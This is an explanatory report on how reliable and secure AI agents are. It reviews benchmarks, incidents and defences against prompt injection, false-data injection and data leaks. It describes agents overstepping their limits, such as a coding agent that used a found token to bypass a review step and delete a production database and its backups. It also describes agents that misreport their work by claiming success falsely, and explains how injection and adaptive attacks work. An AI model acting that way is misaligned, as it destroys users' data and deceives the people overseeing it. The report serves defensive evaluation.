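Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurement of agent reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks (GAIA) and simulated customer service (τ-bench), running each task five times. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA.

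The narrower study *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) points the other way. It had agents diagnose faults in software systems, with three runs per case. Switching from Luna to Sol, a stronger model, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so nearly all of the benefit was in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and the newest models they tested predate the strongest ones of late 2026. Reliability can evidently improve quickly on some kinds of work, so a firm has to measure it on its own tasks.

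### A clear specification

The easiest safeguard is to tell the agent what it needs to know before it starts. For the mail assistant, that means customer numbers as well as surnames, a definition of a closed enquiry, and a list of what it may attach. This prevents errors caused by guessing, which agents do even when they can ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an unreadable placeholder and let the model either act or ask. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science laboratory and 95% in a web shop. Some responses from the models tested noted that the task was missing but went ahead anyway.

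A specification can fail because its author didn't foresee a question, or because the agent doesn't follow it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Its user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes, but nothing in the software enforced it. The wording of an instruction can also affect the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled tool failures well but gave different results when someone rephrased the same instruction.

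### Asking when information is missing

HiL-Bench, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, measures whether agents notice gaps in a task and ask about them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* The benchmark started from 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Human annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, one query asks for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how quick. The agent can send questions to a tool named ask_human, which uses a separate language model to reply. The model gives the missing answer if the question is about a real gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

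The study included only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without the answers but could usually solve with them. Most gaps become apparent only during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had only the task description and 61% when it could also look at the database. A round of questions before the work starts would therefore miss most of them.

Since an agent could find every gap by asking about everything, the benchmark also scores the quality of its questions:

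Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%.

In the original results, models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information and 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for more. GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

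Those results are now out of date. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page put Muse Wonder at about 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59%. Opus 4.6 scored 38% there and 24% in the paper, so the test conditions must differ, but that 14-point gap is too small to explain the whole rise in scores. The original results counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, and the ranking appears to do the same. For a user who runs the agent once, a score of 80% could therefore mean a success rate as low as 42%, if failures are random, or as high as 80%, if the same tasks fail each time.

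Instructions can change how often an agent asks questions, but the effect varies between agents. In the follow-up *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told programming agents in strong terms that they would fail if they didn't ask. Combined with a custom question tool and guidance on when to ask, these instructions raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from existing code. A firm that changes its model or agent software should therefore test again whether the agent asks.

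Asking for clarification helps an agent finish its task more than it helps the agent stay within limits. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that clarification would raise completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would do little to reduce violations of constraints. A likely reason is that an agent can keep working when a prohibition is missing but not when the goal is. An agent also has to be in doubt before it will ask. If the mail assistant's search returns only one of the two customers with the same surname, the assistant has no reason to ask which one the user meant.

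### Tests and independent checks

Checking the result can catch errors that the agent never suspected. Li and colleagues graded each run by inspecting the records it left, and accepted any route to the right result. In some runs, an agent reported success after changing the wrong record or giving a record the wrong status. Such changes made up about 10% of failures on average, though only 2% for Claude Opus 5. Far more often, agents failed to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and some carried on as if the action had worked. Someone relying on the agent's own report would have missed both kinds of failure.

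For the mail assistant, ordinary software could compare the customer number in an attachment with the number on record for the recipient's address, and block the email if they differ. That would catch the mix-up between two surnames every time, provided the records are right. It wouldn't catch a wrong expiry date in the body of the message, because the software doesn't compare the date with the contract.

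A test gives much weaker assurance when the agent writes it. Suppose the assistant mistakes the contract's end date for the last day to give notice. If it then writes a test of its own reply, the test will probably check for the same wrong date, and the reply will pass. An agent that can edit its tests may also loosen one that fails. The firm should have someone else derive the tests from the original request and store them where the agent can't change them. A second model that reviews the reply may misread the contract in the same way.

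Good tests can also make an unreliable model useful. Qwen3.8-27B, a comparatively small model, completed 89% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% all 20 times. A firm that can reliably test whether a result is correct could let such a model retry until it succeeds. This only works if failed attempts have no lasting effects, so it suits drafting text or writing code but not issuing refunds.

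### Trial runs and staged release

In a trial run, the agent's software shows what an action would do without carrying it out, or the agent works on a copy. This catches errors that are visible in the planned action, such as a deletion list that includes a live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a version of this at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway collects changes in a list that shows how they would alter the current system, and none takes effect until the user deploys them. The list prevents a mistake only if the user spots it and the agent can't make the same change another way.

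A successful trial run is weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software, because the agent may act differently the next time. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times each through 73 emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. In 31% of the model-task combinations, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a model omitted a required step, it had often completed that step in another run. The firm should therefore have the trial run produce a fixed list of changes for ordinary software to apply exactly, because an agent that repeats the task for real may make changes the firm has not tested.

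Staged release limits how many people an unforeseen error can affect. The mail assistant might at first only draft replies for staff, then answer questions about dates by itself, and later send attachments. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from an isolated pilot to live work, and set higher minimums for agents whose output nobody reviews. By their reasoning, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when a person reviews the work but too low when nobody does.

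A pilot can easily miss rare errors. With the 5% limit used for the reruns, the firm would need 299 correctly addressed replies in a row to rule out a rate of one misdirected file in a hundred. The evidence also becomes outdated when the firm changes the model, the tools or the customer database. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose release gates that become stricter as harm becomes harder to reverse, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the scheme empirically.

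### A deleted database and the limits of undo

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine reports that it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for tests, when it had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it alone. It found an access token on the user's machine. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited purpose, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single command to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and afterwards the backups appeared to be gone too. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database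 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed which environment the command would affect and had not checked. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent made an error in guessing wrong, and it also acted overeagerly by using a token that nobody had given it for the task.

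Several safeguards could have stopped this. The agent could have asked for help when its credentials failed. A token with narrower permissions would have made the command impossible. Railway's reviewable list of changes would have shown the deletion, but the agent bypassed it by sending the command directly to Railway's API. Undo came closest to working. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. If the API had had the same delay, PocketOS could have restored its database within minutes, whatever had led the agent to delete it. Railway later recovered the data, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

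Backups fail when the agent can delete them along with the original, or when nobody has checked that they work. Earlier in 2026, another programming agent deleted 2.5 years of data and the backups from DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the owner, Alexey Grigorev, then kept more backups in more places, tested daily that they could be restored, and switched on deletion protection, none of which changed the agent itself.

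Undoing an error also depends on someone noticing it in time. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a wrong renewal date in one customer's record may go unnoticed until long after a 48-hour window has closed. Some actions can't be undone even with a backup, such as when the mail assistant sends a file to a stranger. The nearest equivalent to undoing them is to hold each outgoing message for a few minutes so that staff or a check can cancel it.

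### Whether a more capable model is safer in every respect

Better models make fewer errors of many kinds, so capability matters to safety. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules in customer service and estimated their own chances of success more accurately. On HiL-Bench, newer models have closed much of the gap.

But the gains are uneven. In the same study by Rabanser and colleagues, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task and vary between them. A higher overall score also does not mean better performance on every kind of work. Claude Opus 5 had the best average in Li and colleagues' test but succeeded in only 50% of runs on hotel and travel bookings, where the older GPT-5.4 reached 68%. GPT-5.4 also had a higher overall average than GPT-6 Astra. A firm that upgrades its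 mail assistant based on a general ranking could make it worse at handling mail.

Greater capability also can't fix some causes of failure, such as a faulty memory store or a missing customer number that only an employee knows. It can even increase the damage, because an agent that can find a forgotten token and work out the right command can get past an obstacle that would have stopped a weaker one. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks and misaligned aims out of their measurements, so a good reliability score doesn't show whether an agent resists attacks or has aligned aims. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the older Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in far fewer runs than Mythos 5 did.

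### What a passed output check leaves open

An agent can reach the correct result and still break rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested for this on τ-bench, which judges an agent largely by the final state of a database. They had GPT-5 read full transcripts of runs by three models and look for broken rules, invented facts and claims about actions that never took place. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one such violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a similar pattern in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke a procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score.

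These figures don't measure leaks. Another model did the judging in Cao and colleagues' study, many of the violations concerned what the agent told the user about the rules, and all three models had a perfect score for protecting personal data. The study is still relevant to leaks because a check of the database's records can miss them. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing changes the database. An agent can therefore open a file it had no reason to open, or send its contents to someone, and still pass the check.

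An injected instruction can go undetected for the same reason. Suppose a customer's email asks when a contract expires and contains hidden text telling the assistant to send a copy of the file to another address. The assistant replies with the right date, marks the enquiry as closed and sends the copy. A check of the date and status would pass. To detect the copy, the firm would have to examine every message the assistant sent and check whether each recipient was entitled to the file.

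## Safeguards against injected instructions and false data

A firm can stop a hidden instruction like the one that made the mail assistant send out a copy of a customer's file in three ways. It can filter incoming text before the model reads it, choose a model trained to ignore instructions from outsiders, or build the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 published defences in much the same way. Eighteen work on text, seven on the model and 16 on the agent's actions. All 41 try to keep outsiders from steering the agent, and 17 also protect confidentiality.

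### Filters on what the agent reads

A filter is usually a small classifier that reads each message, web page or file and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is high, the software removes the text or stops the task. Anthropic recommends checking the results of trusted tools as strictly as web pages, because a connector that passed a security audit can still fetch a document containing an injection. A method that takes less computation leaves the text in place but marks it, for example by putting labels around it or repeating the user's request after it.

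Filters are easy to add to an existing agent, but they mostly recognise familiar wording. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 326 of 935 planted instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a harder test of two versions of Prompt Guard, using 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one of them claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. One version had a 43% chance of ranking a random hostile email above a random harmless one, and the other had a 59% chance. Guessing would give 50%.

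No filter could have done well on that test by reading the email alone, because whether the claim is false depends on what the user authorised, and the email doesn't contain that information. A filter on the mail assistant's inbox can therefore catch crude attacks with little effort, but an email that passes it may still be an attack.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the agent's model to follow its developer and user, and to treat tool output only as information. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers insert a simulated injection into the data for an ordinary task and train the model to respond as it would have to the clean version. SecOPD's variant scores every token of the response, including the reasoning, against what the original model would have produced from the clean data.

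With this training, a single attack rarely succeeds. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts each try based on earlier results. Repetition alone could account for the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The 100-attempt figure matters more to the firm because anyone can send the mail assistant a hundred messages.

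Stronger attackers succeed more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents search for injections in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts per task. An attack succeeded if the model made a specified tool call unrelated to the user's request.

| Model under attack | Tasks broken within 150 attempts | Tasks broken within 320 attempts |
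|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacking model in these tests. When weaker Gemini models attacked it instead, no attack succeeded within 150 attempts. A resistance score therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defender, and can become outdated when a better attacking model appears.

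Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals, because a model may refuse an obviously harmful call even after an injection has misled it. The attacking agents received a score after each attempt, while a stranger writing to the firm would see only the replies. The stranger could, however, practise on the same model elsewhere and send the firm only the message that worked.

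Tests of complete products also give higher figures than single attempts on a benchmark. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on agents in more than 50 simulated services. Claude Code was the most resistant product, with attacks succeeding about 25% of the time, while indirect attacks on agents built with Google's ADK toolkit succeeded 55.7% of the time. The researchers had first optimised the attacks against another agent, and the models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. Agents were more vulnerable when working with email, messages and calendars than with payments or shopping.

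Training against injection can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88%. On another set of emails, neither model obeyed the planted instructions, but SecAlign warned the user about only 55% of them, compared with 90% for the original. The comparison covers only one training method and one model, so these effects may not be typical. A firm that switches to a hardened model should still check that the model reports attacks and stays within the user's request.

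### A plan that outsiders cannot rewrite

The third approach is to assume that a model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and to limit what can happen when it does. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One chooses actions and never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's first model, the planner, writes a plan for the user's request as a short computer program. Ordinary software then runs the program, calls the second model whenever the plan needs something from untrusted text, and checks a policy before each tool call.

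Suppose the firm's staff ask the mail assistant to answer new enquiries about contract dates and to pass everything else to them. The planner might write this plan:

| Step | What carries it out | What hostile text in the email could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the next message | Mail tool | Nothing |
| Decide whether it asks for a contract date | Second model, answering yes or no | The answer |
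| If yes, fetch the file for the sender's address | Customer file tool | Nothing, if the mail server has verified the address |
| Find the date in the file | Second model | Nothing, because this call receives only the file |
| Send the date to the sender | Mail tool, after a policy check | Nothing |
| If no, pass the message to staff | Mail tool | What the staff read |

Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to copy the file to another address. The planner never reads the email. The second model does, and the instruction may mislead it, but it can only return yes or no, and no step in the plan copies a file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general rule that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the software follows, but can't add a new one.

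The plan alone is not enough if it has to use a value from the email. Suppose the staff ask the assistant to send each customer's contract to whatever address the customer gives. An attacker then only has to supply an address, because sending a contract is already part of the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that the second model extracts from an email keeps its untrusted label. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a policy can then block a confidential document from being sent to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. The same policy would block sending to a customer's genuine new address until someone at the firm had confirmed it.

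Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers reported the following results. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the kinds of injection it was built to stop succeeded.

The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a message sender. An instruction planted in the database never reached the planners of the first two agents. But the coordinator included text from the database in its request to the message sender, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. On a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded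 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. When the researchers sent untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded.

A product that borrows CaMeL's ideas may not offer the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's policy checks to command-line agents, without the full two-model design, and found no measurable gain in security. A defence inside the model did improve security. The researchers limit the finding about CaMeL's checks to their own adaptation, but buyers have reason to ask for tests of the actual product.

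### Attackers who know the defence

Many of the best results for defences come from static tests, which can be misleading because they use attacks written without knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters, marked prompts and specially trained models, with attacks adapted to each one. Reported attack success had been near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

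A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much by itself, because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, tested its own models with an automated attack, but in most cases the attack never received a signal it could learn from. The paper therefore does not present the result as evidence of robustness.

Defences outside the model have faced fewer adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are allowed. A language model writes the rules and can relax them during the task, so the researchers aimed their adaptive attack at that model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for the adaptive attack when Progent was used.

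That is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. The researchers suspect that the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one because their changes made it less persuasive to the agent itself. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar compared defences inside the prompt with a monitor that allowed only the actions a task required. The monitor let through 1.3% of static attacks with one small model and 7.7% with another, compared with 12% and 0% for marked text combined with a detector. Every defence inside the prompt eventually failed against simulated adaptive attacks, but the simulation assumed that such defences weaken with repeated attempts, which the researchers'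 own measurements on the larger model contradicted.

Their clearest finding is that a firm blocks more harmful tool calls when it writes more precise rules. They ran 33 harmful variants of tool calls through four monitors. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments 18, stricter checks six, and permissions tied to the particular task only one. A list of permitted tools might allow the assistant to send mail, whereas a task-specific permission would allow it only to send a particular customer's contract date to that customer.

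Kurakin and colleagues also attacked a commercial version of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Their attack succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts each, while an older automated attack succeeded in two. A limit enforced by software is probably harder to defeat than a filter, but none of these studies tested a complete system like CaMeL against a strong adaptive attacker.

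### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can plan everything in advance only if the user can say beforehand what it should do. In much office work, the user can't. For example, a manager may ask an agent to follow the steps in a supplier's manual, or to order from whichever supplier quotes the lowest price. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences can't support such tasks without a person's help, and that this limitation doesn't show up in benchmarks of fixed tasks.

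The AgentPI benchmark uses tasks that require the agent to act on what it finds, such as filling in an account number, choosing between two actions, calculating a result or following a document the user has named. Eight defences were tested on it. Four changed the prompt by repeating the request, marking outside text, paraphrasing it or adding a warning. The other four controlled the agent's actions. Tool Filter limited the available tools, Task Shield checked each step against the user's task, Melon compared the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request, and Progent enforced rules on tool calls.

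The prompt changes had almost no downside but gave little protection. Progent and Melon stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed an account number, a condition or a calculation. In those cases the agent used the right tool for the right task, so checking whether the action was permitted did not reveal the attack. When there was no attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed to below 30%. Task Shield tripled the running time. The agent ran faster with Progent than with no defense, but only because Progent refused so many tasks early.

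All these results come from GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by late-2026 standards. A current model would probably complete more tasks and resist more attacks. But the action checks have the same weakness with any model, because a transfer to the wrong account can satisfy a rule that only requires a transfer.

### False data instead of orders

Choi and colleagues studied this weakness in a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. In what they call agent data injection, the attacker disguises text as a fact that the agent has good reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier check, instead of giving the agent orders. The agent continues with the user's task but works from false information.

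The researchers used 96 AgentDojo tasks, with 935 attacks that planted instructions and 108 that planted false data. With no added defence, planted instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, because GPT-5.2's training already made it resist almost all of them. With added defences, the rate ranged from 0 to 0.7%. The results for planted false data were very different.

| Defence | What it does | Success of planted false data |
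|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a second model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from execution | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | Makes genuine records hard to imitate | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted text from the planner | 25.0% |
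| CaMeL, normal setting | Also labels data and checks policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Enforces rules on tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 and referred 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. It checks for actions that don't fit the user's request, and the actions in these attacks did fit. CaMeL without policies kept the false data away from its planner, but the second model extracted the wrong value and the plan used it. In the normal setting, a programming error removed the untrusted labels from values when the second model extracted them, so fixing it should improve on the 23.1%.

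Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it completed only 36.5% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. A firm might accept that rate for payments, but probably not for a general assistant. Agents completed 81.4% of tasks with Progent and 83.3% with the random codes. The codes stopped attacks that had to imitate a particular field. They failed when the agent processed a whole list, such as when adding up a payment history, and included a false entry that had no code.

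An agent that refuses instructions from outsiders can still believe false information from them. Suppose an outsider's email convinces the mail assistant that a customer wrote it. The assistant looks up that customer's file and answers the outsider's question, as the firm wants it to do for a real customer. A product test that counts only obeyed instructions would miss this failure. Choi and colleagues found similar mistakes in real products. ChatGPT and Claude attributed emails to the wrong sender, and three programming agents accepted malicious code because they believed they had already reviewed it.

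The practical remedy for the mail assistant is to have ordinary software restrict it to the sender's own file. The software selects the file using the address from the mail server, so nothing in the email affects the choice. This doesn't help with information that exists only in the email, such as a customer's claim to have cancelled last month.

### An argument that some attacks will always work

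Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests, because some requests depend on claims that nobody can check. Suppose an email from a customer's address asks the assistant to send the contract to the customer's new accountant. The assistant should send it if the customer wrote the email (situation *w*⁺), but not if an attacker wrote it from the customer's hijacked account (situation *w*⁻).

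Let *O*(*w*) stand for everything the assistant can observe in situation *w*, including the results of any checks it has made. If *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻), the assistant must send the contract with the same probability *p* in both situations. It then wrongly sends the contract in *w*⁻ with probability *p*, and wrongly refuses in *w*⁺ with probability 1 − *p*. Since

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. Better training can change *p*, but it can't reduce both errors at once.

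The proof is correct, but it's narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't depend on anything about language models, so a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same dilemma. It also assumes a pair of situations that the assistant can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the proof doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment, and that further verification can separate the two. For example, if the firm rings the customer on a number it already holds, the assistant no longer observes the same thing in both situations. Their broader claim that attackers can always invent a story the available checks don't cover is a plausible forecast, not part of the proof.

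The proof also does not rule out stopping every attack of this kind. A firm can set *p* to zero and refuse all such requests, but it will then turn away real accountants too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful each error is. If one request in 200 is forged, and a leaked contract does 1,000 times as much harm as a refusal, then sending does five times as much harm on average as refusing. Attackers can also change these odds, since forgeries will become more common once people learn that they work.

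In the paper's most striking experiment, the researchers gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that didn't authorise it to send anything. A second model repeatedly revised hostile emails to get the assistant to reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. The best revised emails also worked on three other models, between 63% and 93% of the time. The experiment doesn't show the proof at work.

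But the assistant could have told these cases apart, because real permission to send would have come from the user, not an email. It failed partly because its instructions let it judge when sending was appropriate and told it not to ask. If the user wants only a summary, a CaMeL-style plan has no step that sends mail, so all of these attacks would have failed. The experiment is strong evidence against letting a model decide from an email whether its user has given permission.

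Stating limits explicitly also helps. In a test with no attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails that combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

### Mistakes, unsanctioned aims and pasted text

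None of these safeguards addresses ordinary mistakes, such as the mix-up between two surnames. A CaMeL policy might block that email if the firm has recorded who may read each file, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a wrong expiry date to the right person.

They also offer little protection against an agent's own misaligned goals, because CaMeL trusts its planner. A planner that aimed to keep the number of open enquiries low could write a plan that attaches complete files to every reply, and the software would carry it out unless a policy forbade it.

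Controls on actions don't protect people from misleading text either. A poisoned document can distort the summary the assistant gives staff, who may then make the harmful decision themselves. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude protection against this from its aims.

Finally, all of these designs normally trust the user's text. If an employee pastes a prompt that a stranger sent, the planner treats the stranger's instructions as the employee's own. Claude did this in an internal Anthropic exercise and sent out passwords in 24 of 25 runs. The firm could have the software mark pasted text as untrusted, but employees often paste instructions they want the assistant to follow.

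## Safeguards against data exposure

A firm's customer files can still leak after it has protected its mail assistant against hidden instructions. Files can get out in other ways, and many injection defences place no limit on where data can go. All 41 defences in the review by Wang and colleagues protect integrity by keeping outsiders from steering the agent, but only 17 also protect confidentiality.

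Fifteen of those 17 act when the agent's software is about to carry out a tool call, because that is when data leave. A filter on incoming mail usually runs before the assistant has opened any customer's file, so it can't check which data will go to whom. Training may lead the model to refuse a planted instruction, but it doesn't limit who can receive the data if the model obeys. At the tool call, the software has both the message and the address, so it can check whether the recipient should receive that content. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that defences at this stage track what a call does to the agent's surroundings.

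The count shows what the defences are designed to protect, not how well they work. Their designers were also trying to stop attackers, but agents disclose data even when nobody is attacking them.

### Leaks with no attacker

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 simulated office tasks that contained no planted instructions. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager an update on job applicants. The manager may see the applicants' experience and references, but the same documents record a past misdemeanour that one applicant disclosed during a background check, and the manager has no right to see that. The coordinator asks for a complete, precise email that keeps the sources' wording. An agent running GPT-6 Astra copied the misdemeanour into the email. The agent did the task it was given and wrote to the right person,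 and no outsider was involved.

Results for five of the 12 agents show that completing tasks and protecting data are separate abilities.

| Model and surrounding software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in a single run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
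| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers had a model rewrite the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. But no request asked for protected information, and the agent could complete every task without disclosing any. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, so a firm has to test the whole product as well as the model.

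Leaks also recur on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of runs, and 46% of tasks had at least one leak in five runs. If the leaks had been random, 86% of tasks would have had one (1 − 0.675⁵ ≈ 0.86). A firm can therefore find many of its problem tasks by running its own routine requests several times and reading what the agent sends.

How much the agents leaked depended heavily on the type of data. Of the data they were supposed to protect, they leaked on average 17% of credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise data that almost everyone treats as sensitive, but to overlook data that are damaging only when certain people see them.

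### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, around this dependence on the recipient. Under the theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. A doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Similarly, the mail assistant may tell a customer when their contract expires but may not tell a competitor who hopes to win the contract.

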